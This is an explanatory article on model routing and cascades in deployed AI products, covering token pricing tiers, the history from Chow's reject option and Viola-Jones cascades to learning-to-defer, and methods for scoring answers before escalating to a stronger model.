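# Model routing, cascades and small specialist models in deployed AI systems

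## How one product can answer through several models

Model routing means running one AI product on several language models, with software choosing which model answers each request. Users of a support assistant or a coding tool see one text box with one name on it, but the product may use a small model for easy questions, a large one for hard questions, and another used only to detect dangerous requests. Developers do this mainly to save money, because models from the same company can differ in price by a factor of a hundred. Some also do it for speed, reliability or safety.

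### Tokens, prices and cost tiers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or short pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the public price list for the Claude models, gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. Companies that build on a model pay one rate per token for the text they send (input) and a higher rate for the text it writes (output). Price lists quote both rates in dollars per million tokens.

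A larger model costs more to run because it needs more computation and more memory. A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, so ten times the parameters means about ten times the computation per token. The chips must also hold all the parameters in memory and reread them at each step of generating the output, so a large model may need many chips while a small one fits on one. Output costs more than input because the model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time.

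Developers now sell their general-purpose models in cost tiers, which differ in price and capability. The table gives standard list prices for the two best-known ranges. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's list as of 4 October 2026, except for Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released three days later. Its price comes from Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). The two higher GPT prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of 21 November 2026, and the two lower ones from an OpenAI help page.

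| Developer | Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 (up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 5.00 |
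| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The most expensive Claude model in the table costs a hundred times as much per token as the cheapest, and the most expensive GPT model eighty times as much. These gaps can change quickly. On 4 October the gap among current Claude models was only tenfold, because the cheapest was Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5 per million input and output tokens. Three days later it was a hundredfold. Competition explains some of the price changes. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, but left the top model's price alone, at a time when cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on American developers. List prices are therefore a poor guide to what a model costs its developer to run, but they are what matters to a customer deciding where to send a request.

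The benefit of paying for a larger model depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's own tests, reported in the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% on a benchmark of operating a computer, while Sonnet 5.5, which costs twenty times as much per token, scored 83.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Haiku scored 39.2% and Sonnet 70.6%. A company with many computer-operation tasks might accept Haiku's lower score, but it probably would not for command-line work. Anthropic recommends Haiku for summaries, classification and database queries, and its larger models for complex programming. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* assigns similar work, such as sorting customer messages and analysing documents in bulk, to the company's lower tiers.

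Thinking effort is one reason the price per token doesn't determine the price of an answer. It is the amount of reasoning text a model produces before it answers, and customers pay for that text as output. The user, the developer or the model itself can set it. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 for the same drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, at five effort settings. The lowest took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents, while the highest took more than five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. For 3.4 cents, the larger Fable 5.1 would write about 680 tokens, or about 500 words. A small model that thinks for a long time can therefore cost more than a large one that answers briefly.

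Caching is the other complication, because it can wipe out the saving from switching to a cheaper model mid-conversation. When a conversation grows long, the provider can store its processed form of the earlier text and charge much less for reading it again, but only the model that produced the stored form can use it. If Opus 5.5 has cached a conversation of 50,000 tokens and re-reading costs $0.20 per million tokens, the next turn costs one cent in input. If the product switches to the nominally cheaper Sonnet 5.5, the new model has to process the whole conversation at $2 per million tokens, and the input for the same turn costs ten cents.

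### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a software company runs a support assistant on a small, a medium and a large model. A customer asks why her latest invoice is higher than the previous one.

Her message first goes to a safety classifier, a separate and usually small model that flags risky requests. (Many systems run a second classifier on the answers.) Her question about an invoice passes. If she had asked for help breaking into someone's account, the product could have refused outright or handed the request to a more cautious model. Fallback means re-running a request on another model because the first was blocked, failed or was unavailable, as when a server is overloaded.

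A router chooses which model will answer a request before any model has answered it. The models it can choose from are its roster. The simplest router is a fixed rule written by an engineer, such as sending all billing questions to the small model. Other routers are trained models that estimate from the wording how hard a request is. Both kinds use only the request, so neither can measure how well the small model would have handled it.

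A roster may also include specialist models, which developers train or tune for a narrow kind of task. These are usually small, and a company might use one just to read figures off invoices. Specialist models are not always cheaper than general ones. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber, for security work, at $20 and $100 per million tokens, twice the price of the general GPT-6 Astra. It lists a legal configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as the ordinary version.

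In the example, the router picks the small model, which drafts an explanation of the invoice. The system then checks the draft, perhaps by scoring the model's confidence, testing that the figures add up, or having another model judge it. If the draft passes, the customer reads it. If it fails, the system discards it and sends her question to the large model. Passing a request to a stronger, more expensive model is called escalation. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system calls a stronger one only if that answer looks unreliable.

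Routers and cascades often appear together, as they do here, but they spend money differently. Call the cheap model of a pair the weak model and the dear one the strong model, and let them cost *w* and *s* per request. If a share *p* of requests ends up with the strong model, the average cost of a request is

- with a router: (1 − *p*) × *w* + *p* × *s*
- with a cascade: *w* + *p* × *s*, plus the cost of the quality check

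Take a million requests of 2,000 input and 500 output tokens each. Haiku 5.5 would handle all of them for $450 and Fable 5.1 for $45,000. A router that sends a fifth of them to Fable brings the bill to $9,360. A cascade that escalates a fifth costs $9,450 before checking. The difference is trifling, since almost the entire bill comes from the requests that reach the strong model. At the older price of Haiku 4.5 the cascade would have cost $900 more than the router instead of $90 more. So cheap small models favour trying the weak model first, although each customer whose request escalates still has to wait for two models in turn. (The sums assume that both models write answers of the same length, which thinking effort can easily upset.)

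Even this modest system has six paths to an answer, not counting server failures, where a path is one possible sequence of classifier, router and model. The small, middle or large model may answer on the first attempt (three paths), the large model may answer after the small or middle model fails the check (two), or the classifier may divert the request to the more cautious model (one). The customer normally can't tell which path her question took.

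### Three meanings of "routing"

Engineers also use "routing" for two other kinds of choice, which appear in the same articles and product pages as the choice between whole models.

A mixture-of-experts model is a single model in which some layers are split into many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small gating component, trained with the rest of the model, chooses a few experts for each token at each of these layers. Customers see one model with one name and one price. The design saves computation because only the chosen experts process the token, but all of them still take up memory. Despite the name, experts rarely correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry.

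Choosing a host is separate from choosing a model. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, any company with suitable chips can sell access to the model, and several often do, at different prices and speeds. Software can then send each request to the cheapest host or to one that is not overloaded. Because the model is the same, its answers should be too, except where hosts set it up differently, for example by compressing its parameters to save memory.

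From here on, "routing" means choosing between whole models. Only this choice changes which system replies to the user, and systems can differ in their training and in what they tend to refuse.

### How common the practice is

OpenAI built a router into ChatGPT in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia publishes an open-source one. The clearest sign of commercial interest is the sale of OpenRouter, a gateway that lets developers use many companies' models with one account and one bill. OpenRouter (2026) reported that in August it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day, across over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. The payments company Stripe announced on 19 August that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter, and on 10 November that the purchase was complete, according to Stripe Japan's press release *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026).

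Stripe did not disclose the price of OpenRouter. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites the New York Times for $7.5 billion and Axios for more than $8 billion. A few days before the announcement, Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) reported over $7 billion. The New York Times figure came from one unnamed person, as Payments Dive notes, and includes $1.5 billion for the founders. All these figures are more than five times the $1.3 billion at which investors valued OpenRouter earlier in the year.

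Traffic has kept growing since. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports 790 trillion tokens for October, nearly 25 times the January figure. About three quarters of that volume came from access keys labeled agentic, up from 8% a year earlier. In agentic software, a model works through a task in many steps. A single agent can make hundreds of requests for one job, and some steps are much easier than others, so a router has more opportunities to match requests to suitable models than it does with a single question.

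The traffic figures show that very many developers use models from several companies, but they do not measure how often software, rather than a person, picks the model, or what share of products chooses between models automatically. A developer who names a model in the request uses OpenRouter only as a gateway and at most lets it choose the host. The figures combine these requests with those in which software picks the model. They also count tokens, so long agent jobs weigh far more than short questions.

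OpenRouter charges a percentage on top of the model's price, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026). It therefore earns more when a request goes to an expensive model, which is an awkward incentive for a company that advertises savings. Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) suggests that routing may become simply a search for the cheapest model that meets a customer's requirements, and that OpenRouter can better afford this under Stripe, where customer relationships matter more than the margin on each sale.

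OpenRouter's chief executive, Alex Atallah, said in Stripe's announcement that "no single model will be optimal for every task". He sells access to many models, so he would be expected to think so. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes on the long-term course of technology, argued more broadly in 2019 that advanced AI would take the form of many specialized services and need not arrive as one general agent. Whether the spread of routing supports Drexler's view depends on whether the models are true specialists or larger and smaller versions of the same generalist. The price lists above contain mostly the latter.

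The other question is what a developer can promise about the safety of the product as a whole. A developer may test a model thoroughly and publish what it refuses to do. But in the support assistant described above, the large model answers on three of the six paths, and other models, which may refuse more or less than it does, answer on the rest.

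## From the reject option to query routing, 1957 to 2024

Routers and cascades are older than language models. In the 1950s, engineers who built machines to read printed characters had to decide when the machine should answer and when it should pass the case to something slower and more expensive, usually a person. Later researchers replaced the person with a larger program, and then trained systems to choose when to use it. From 2020, researchers applied the same ideas to models that companies charge for by the call.

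### Letting a machine decline to answer

A character reader assigns a probability to each character a smudged mark might be. A wrong answer may go unnoticed, so designers let the machine withhold its answer and send the mark for a second scan or to a clerk. Engineers call this the reject option. Chow (1957) assigned losses to errors, rejections and correct answers, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. He returned to the subject at IBM in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which is included in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

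The derivation is short. Let an error cost 1, a rejection cost *d* and a correct answer cost nothing. Let *m* be the probability of the most likely character, given the image. If the machine names that character, it is wrong with probability 1 − *m*. Naming any other character would be wrong more often, so only two expected costs matter:

- answer: 1 − *m*
- reject: *d*

Under Chow's rule, the machine should answer when *m* is at least 1 − *d*.

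If a wrong digit costs $1 to correct and a clerk's check costs 20 cents, then *d* is 0.2, and the machine should answer only when its best guess has at least an 80% chance of being right. Suppose it gives a smudged mark a 70% chance of being a 7, a 25% chance of being a 1 and a 5% chance of being anything else. Answering "7" would cost 30 cents on average, so the mark goes to the clerk. For a cleaner mark with a 95% chance of being a 7, answering would cost 5 cents on average, so the machine should answer.

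*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same rejection cost of 0.2 and points out that once the probability is above 0.8, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. A method therefore has to put cases on the correct side of the threshold, but it doesn't have to estimate exact probabilities.

Rejections also bring diminishing returns, as Chow's 1970 paper shows. A case exactly at the threshold has a probability *d* of being an error. Rejecting it removes *d* of an error on average, and the rest of the time it throws away a correct answer. As the designer lowers *d* to catch more errors, each further rejection catches fewer. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same width. If the centres lie two standard deviations apart, his formulas give these results:

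| Rejection cost *d* | Share of cases rejected | Errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.20 | 33% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 0.7% |

Rejecting the most doubtful third of cases removes more than 11 percentage points of error, while rejecting another third removes fewer than four. The same thing happens when a system sends doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of rejecting them. The first escalations correct many mistakes, but later ones mostly produce a second answer to questions that the weak model got right.

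Chow also showed that the error rate of an optimal machine can be calculated from its rejection rates at different thresholds. An operator can therefore find the error rate by counting rejections, without checking the answers.

All this assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain estimation errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Systems that act on a model's confidence still have this weakness, and a language model's confidence is harder to measure than a character reader's.

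### Many cheap stages in a row

Chow's machine hands its doubtful cases to a person, whereas Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, handed them to another classifier, and then another, to find faces in photographs quickly. Their detector slides a small square window over the picture at many positions and sizes and classifies each window as a face or a non-face. According to Viola and Jones's *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, a typical image has about 50,000 windows and at most a few dozen faces. At 15 images a second, the detector has to judge 750,000 windows every second.

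The face detector in Viola and Jones (2004), *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, has 38 stages, which generally become more complex along the chain. Any stage can discard an image window, and only windows that pass all 38 count as faces. The first stage compares the brightness of a few rectangles, because the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. This takes about 60 processor instructions and rejects about half of the non-faces while keeping nearly every face. The next stage measures ten such features and rejects 80% of the non-faces. Viola and Jones trained each later stage on non-faces that had fooled the earlier ones.

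A stage in this design can be quite poor at recognizing faces, as long as it almost never discards one. Consider ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces reaching them and pass 30% of the non-faces. Since each rate refers only to the windows that reach the stage, the rates multiply:

- faces kept: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90
- non-faces passed: 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

The whole chain keeps about 90% of faces and passes about 6 non-faces in a million. With 50,000 windows per image, that is one false alarm in every three or four images. Viola and Jones also built a single 200-feature classifier, which found 95% of faces but raised a false alarm on one non-face in 14,084, or three to four false alarms per image.

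The cascade needs little computation because faces are rare. Suppose each of the ten stages measures 20 features. Every window goes through the first stage, but only 30% of non-faces reach the second and 9% the third, so the average non-face requires about 29 feature measurements. A face usually goes through all ten stages, and the average face requires about 191. When nearly all windows are non-faces, the average across all windows is about 29, compared with 200 for a single classifier that measures every feature. If half the windows contained faces, the average would rise to 110, and nearly half of the reduction would be lost.

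Viola and Jones ran almost this comparison. Their cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and nearly ten times as fast. Their full 2001 detector had 6,061 features but evaluated an average of only ten per image window.

Cascades suit ordinary chatbot questions less well than face detection. A face detector can discard windows without a face and do no further work on them, but a chatbot has to answer nearly every question. The cheap model must write a full answer before the system can decide whether to keep it, and a wrong answer can look much like a right one. Hard questions are also far more common than faces are among image windows, so the strong model still accounts for most of the bill. Dangerous requests fit the pattern better because they are rare in most products. A cheap safety classifier can clear the great majority of requests,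 leaving a slower check for the rest.

### Training the selector with the specialists

Every stage of a face detector checks whether a window of the image contains a face. Ten years earlier, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) had introduced the mixture of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They instead divided a task between several small networks and trained them together with the component that chooses among them.

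A selector, the gating network, looks at the input and gives each expert *i* a share *pᵢ*, with the shares adding up to 1. Each expert produces an output *oᵢ*. If the correct output is *y*, training reduces the loss

−log Σᵢ *pᵢ* exp(−½ ‖*y* − *oᵢ*‖²)

The exponential is close to 1 for an expert whose output is near the correct one and close to 0 for an expert that is far off. An expert with a large share and a good output therefore accounts for most of the sum, and training adjusts that expert the most. If one expert happens to do slightly better on a certain kind of input, it learns more from those inputs, and the gating network learns to give it a larger share of them. The other experts learn little from those inputs and drift towards different ones. The specialties develop from small initial differences, without anyone defining them beforehand.

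Jacobs and colleagues tested this procedure on vowel recognition and reported that it split the task into suitable subtasks, each of which a very simple network could solve. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, compared the design with a single network on a harder vowel task and again found that it divided the work in interesting ways. Recognizing vowels from a handful of measurements is a small problem, so these experiments showed that the mechanism works but gave little evidence of how far it would scale. It was used at large scale much later, inside the layers of single language models.

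A company that routes between commercial models cannot use the main advantage of this method, because its router cannot make the models specialize. The models were already trained by other companies, mostly to be good at everything, so the buyer can only find out where they already differ.

### Handing cases to an expert with known weaknesses

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty. That is reasonable if the clerk is always right, but human experts make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, took this into account when training the model. They called their method learning to defer and contrasted it with rejection learning, in which a model learns when to decline without information about who will take over.

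Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the approach a firmer mathematical basis. The model can choose any of the ordinary classes or one extra option, "defer". For an input *x* with correct label *y*, the loss is

- if the model answers: 1 when it is wrong, 0 when it is right
- if the model defers: 1 when the expert is wrong, 0 when the expert is right

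Experts also cost money. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general cost for deferring, which is *α* + *β* when the expert is wrong and *β* when the expert is right. Here *β* is the cost of consulting the expert, and *α* is the weight given to the expert's mistakes.

The best decision follows by the same reasoning as Chow's. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model's best answer is right and *e*(*x*) the probability that the expert's is. The expected loss is 1 − *m*(*x*) from answering and *α*(1 − *e*(*x*)) + *β* from deferring, so the model should defer when the loss from deferring is smaller. If the expert is equally reliable on every input, the expected loss from deferring is constant, and the best rule is again Chow's confidence threshold.

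Three invented questions show what happens otherwise. The "expert" here is a larger model, *α* is 1 and consulting it costs 0.1.

| Question | Small model right | Large model right | Loss if small model answers | Loss if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clause in a long contract | 70% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| An obscure internal product code | 70% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A tricky calculation | 85% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

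A threshold of 80% sends the contract and the product code to the large model and leaves the calculation with the small one, for a total expected loss of 0.90. If we instead compare the last two columns row by row, the contract and the calculation go to the large model and the product code stays with the small one, for a total of 0.56. No threshold would get all three right, because the small model is equally confident about the contract and the product code, but only the contract should go to the large model.

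In learning to defer, a model trained alongside its expert can also neglect cases the expert handles well and concentrate on the rest, even if this makes the model worse on its own. Madras and colleagues found in experiments that learning to defer gave higher accuracy than rejection learning at each rate of deferral. The best combinations of model and decision-maker outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier alone. The method also gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness.

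The loss above is hard to minimize directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. A small change in the model's parameters usually leaves it unchanged, so the training procedure can't tell which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute that generalizes cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. For each training example, the substitute rewards the correct class, and also rewards "defer" if the expert got that example right. They proved that it is consistent, meaning roughly that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the best decisions under the original loss.

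Their method needs samples of the expert's decisions. These are expensive to collect from a doctor, but a developer can get them from a language model by running it on the training questions at the usual price. The developer then has to judge which answers were good, which is harder for free text than for a diagnosis from a fixed list.

Learning to defer is still an active field. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on choosing among several experts, experts who change over time, and dividing questions among language models. The most important lesson of this research for routing is that a router has to estimate both how difficult a question is for the weak model and whether the strong model would do better.

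### Paying by the call

By 2020 several cloud companies were selling image, speech and text classifiers for a fee per call, and customers could easily send the same input to more than one. *FrugalML* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2020) applied the earlier ideas to these services. Its system calls one service, then uses the label and confidence score returned to determine whether to pay for another. It learns from labelled examples which services to use within the customer's budget.

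The same three researchers extended the approach to language models in *FrugalGPT* (2023). A language model writes text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so there is no simple equivalent of the top-class probability that Chow used. Their cascade instead uses a separately trained scorer to judge each answer.

In *Hybrid LLM* (2024), Ding, Mallick and colleagues moved the decision earlier, before either model answers. Their router uses only the question to predict whether the small model would do about as well as the large one. The operator can change at any time how much quality to trade for savings.

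*RouteLLM* (2024), by Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, introduced people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers as training data for routers. Its routers also worked on some pairs of models that were not used in training, which matters to a developer whose set of models changes every few months.

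## Cascades: answering cheaply first and escalating when in doubt

A cascade gives the weak model's answer a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the answer is to be good. If the score reaches the operator's threshold, the user gets that answer. If not, the strong model answers the request from scratch. The hard part of building a cascade is finding a score that is reliable and takes little compute to produce.

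### Cost and accuracy in a worked example

The average cost of a cascade per request is the weak model's cost, plus the cost of the check, plus the escalation rate times the strong model's cost. Suppose the weak model costs 1 unit per request, the check 0.5 and the strong model 20. If the system escalates 30% of requests, the average is 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.5, compared with 20 for always using the strong model. The cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 92.5% of requests. This break-even rate falls as the price gap between the models narrows, and would be 50% if the strong model cost 3 units.

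For accuracy, let the weak model be right on 80 of 100 requests. The strong model fixes 70% of the weak model's errors and keeps 95% of its successes, so on its own it gets 14 + 76 = 90 right. Suppose that the 30 escalated requests include 15 of the weak model's 20 errors:

- 70 answers kept from the weak model: 65 right
- 15 weak errors escalated: 10.5 right
- 15 weak successes escalated: 14.25 right

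The cascade is 89.75% accurate, almost the same as the strong model, for three eighths of the price. This result depends on using the score to catch 15 of the 20 errors. The next table keeps the escalation rate at 30% and varies only how well the score identifies errors.

| Quality of the score | Weak errors among the 30 escalated | Accuracy of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 93.5% |
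| As in the example | 15 | 89.75% |
| No better than chance | 6 | 83.0% |
| Worse than chance | 3 | 80.75% |

With a useless score, the cascade still costs 7.5 but reaches only 83%. A random router would reach the same 83% for 6.7, because it sends each request to only one model. To get back to 89.75%, the operator would have to escalate 97.5% of requests and pay 21, more than the strong model costs alone. A perfect score would make the cascade more accurate than the strong model, because the weak model gets four requests right that the strong one gets wrong.

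### Ways to score an answer

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its tokens as it writes. The model computes these anyway, although many providers do not disclose them. The system has to combine them into one number, and the obvious methods have flaws. Multiplying them penalizes long answers, since ten tokens at 0.99 each give 0.90 but a hundred give 0.37. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) points out that averaging can overcorrect, so that the system escalates short answers instead, and that both methods can hide a single very uncertain token. Suppose a user asks for the year of a treaty, and the model answers in a 30-token sentence with a probability of 0.3 for the year and 0.99 for every other token. The geometric average is still 0.95.

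Using the lowest token probability would catch the doubtful year, but it does not solve the problem in general. In *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026), it beat the length-adjusted average on one benchmark of trivia questions and did worse on the other four benchmarks. A system can also ask the model to state its confidence in words, which works with any provider. However, *LoMASA* (2026), which describes a sales assistant whose cascade ends with a human, notes that such statements tend to be overconfident.

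*FrugalGPT* scores answers with DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than any of those it grades, which predicts from a question and an answer whether the answer is correct. An optimizer then chooses three models, their order and the score thresholds to get the best performance within a budget. One task was to tell from a news headline which way the gold price had moved. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimizer put GPT-J first, J1-Large second and GPT-4 last. The system kept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96, and otherwise kept J1-Large's if it scored above 0.37. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because, on about 6% of headlines, GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong.

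On three tasks, Chen and colleagues' cascade matched the best single model for 59% to 98% less money, at 2023 prices. The scorer costs little to run, but it needs labelled examples that resemble the requests it will score, so a change in what users ask can make it unreliable. It can also give low scores to good answers. In one case, all three models gave the same answer, and the operator still had to pay for all three.

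*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) avoids training a scorer by having the weak model check its own answers to questions about a supplied text. The model receives the text, the question, its answer and four worked examples of checking, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The system repeats this several times with some randomness and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as the score. In one example, the text dated a Chinese emperor's first tea to about 2737 BC. Llama 2 13B answered "1990", but labelled that answer incorrect when it checked it against the text.

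These verdicts are noisy, so *AutoMix* can replace the threshold with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. Here the hidden situation is how well each model would answer the question, and the verdicts are evidence about it. The method maximizes performance minus *λ* times cost, where *λ* is the weight the operator gives to cost. It can learn what the verdicts usually mean from as few as 50 labelled examples. On questions about research papers, it learned that the lowest scores from Mistral 7B, a small model, marked questions that GPT-4 would probably fail too, so it kept the small model's answer to those questions, whereas a threshold would have escalated them.

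Aggarwal and colleagues reported cutting costs by more than half at comparable quality. They priced the check the same as the weak model's answer, because the long text accounts for most of the cost of both. Their method does not cover commonsense reasoning or factual questions answered from memory, where the model has no text to check against.

A system can also ask the weak model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The result is zero if all the answers agree and largest if they all differ. On school mathematics problems, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher value than a randomly chosen right one about 87% of the time.

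Sampling is expensive because the system generates every sample for every request, including those it never escalates. Pishehvar and colleagues showed that with *k* samples and an escalation rate *r*, the strong model must cost more than *k*/(1 − *r*) times as much as the weak one before the cascade saves anything. With ten samples and 30% escalation, it must cost more than 14.3 times as much. One of their own pairs of models, which differ in size by a factor of about twelve, falls short of this.

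On artificial arithmetic problems, estimating a question's difficulty only by counting its digits and operations worked as well as the sampling-based score. A router could therefore have made the same decisions before any model answered.

A separate judge model can grade the answer too. The operator doesn't need to supply training data, and the judge may not make the same mistakes as the weak model, but it adds a call to every request. Bouchard left judges, repeated sampling and stated confidence out of the comparison for this reason. A judge that could not have answered the question may accept a fluent wrong answer. Using the strong model as the judge reduces that problem but can cost nearly as much as having it answer, especially when the request includes a long document.

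The next table puts these options into the worked example, with 30% escalated. The judge prices are invented.

| Score | Checking cost | Average cost per request | Break-even escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities or a very small trained scorer | about 0 | 7 | 95% |
| Self-check at the weak model's price | 1 | 8 | 90% |
| Medium-sized judge | 5 | 12 | 70% |
| Ten samples (nine extra) | 9 | 16 | 50% |
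| Strong model as judge, at full price | 20 | 27 | none |

### When the weak model is confidently wrong

No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if they have the same score. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was near zero for both correct and incorrect answers in the small models it tested.

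Repeated sampling doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake each time, since ten identical wrong answers count as perfect agreement. Token probabilities could in principle catch some of these cases, because a model may repeat an answer while giving its words only modest probabilities. But on artificial arithmetic, Pishehvar and colleagues found that token confidence did worse than chance in four measurements, because wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than correct ones. Escalating the least confident answers would then mostly escalate correct ones, as in the bottom row of the accuracy table.

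Raising the threshold to catch confident errors is expensive, because the system also escalates many good answers. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) notes that overconfidence is worst on questions that need a lot of reasoning, where escalation would help most. Where an outside check exists, such as running tests on code, it is more promising because its result does not depend on the model's confidence.

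### When a confidence threshold is enough

As in learning to defer, the best rule compares both models' chances of being right, while a confidence threshold uses only the weak model's. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that the threshold does equally well in a cascade of two fixed models if ranking requests by the weak model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the strong model. This is true, for example, when the strong model is equally reliable on every request, which is the case Chow's rule covers.

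Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the two orders differ, using image classifiers:

- **Specialist second model.** A small general classifier passed images to a larger one trained on all the dog pictures but only 2% or 4% of the others. The confidence threshold sent it difficult pictures of everything, including many that it was bad at.
- **Noisy labels.** Some classes had random labels, so neither model could do better than chance on them. The small model's confidence was low there, and the threshold wasted escalations on them.
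- **Changed mix of inputs.** Some classes were rare in training but as common as the others in the test. The larger model coped better with these rare classes, which the small model's confidence did not reflect.

In all three cases, the plain threshold did worse than a small extra network that reads the first model's probabilities and predicts whether the second model would improve the result. But when both models were ordinary generalists, the threshold worked about as well. The extra network could also overfit. When the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, one version of the network did well on its training data but poorly on new images.

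Bouchard provides similar evidence for language models, from eight models and five benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, scorers that read the question and answer raised accuracy more when trained to predict the benefit of escalating rather than only whether the current answer was correct. But an untrained score, the average of token certainty, was the best of the nine scores tested on the fifth benchmark and one of the other four. A simple threshold is therefore a reasonable starting point for a cascade of generalists, but a poor choice if the second model is a specialist.

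Even between generalist models, escalation can fail when a question is hard for both. Pishehvar and colleagues observe that escalation helps mainly at medium difficulty, because the weak model already gets the easy questions right and both models fail the hardest ones. In their test on obscure facts, escalation was the wrong remedy because both models lacked the knowledge.

Bouchard gives a formula for this effect. Let *a* be the weak model's accuracy and *b* the strong model's. Let *A* be the probability that a request the weak model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, and let *B* be the same probability for the strong model's right and wrong answers. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over random escalation is

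*a*(1 − *a*)(*A* − ½) − *b*(1 − *b*)(*B* − ½)

If the weak model is 80% accurate, the strong model is 90% accurate and *A* = 0.85, the gain is 5.6 percentage points when the score is unrelated to the strong model's success (*B* = 0.5). The gain falls to 2.9 points when the score mostly reflects general difficulty (*B* = 0.8). The score identifies the weak model's errors equally well in both cases, but in the second the cascade escalates more requests that the strong model also gets wrong.

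General difficulty also helps explain why longer cascades add so little accuracy. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy further in 118 of 135 comparisons, and added at most 0.43 points in the other 17.

### Choosing again after each answer

An ordinary cascade moves up in a fixed order, whereas a router cannot correct its one choice. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, merged the two in a scheme called cascade routing. It estimates the quality and cost of every model for the request and looks for the model, or set of models, with the highest

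estimated quality − *λ* × estimated cost

It runs the cheapest model in the chosen set, uses the answer to update the estimates, and decides again whether to stop or to call any of the remaining models.

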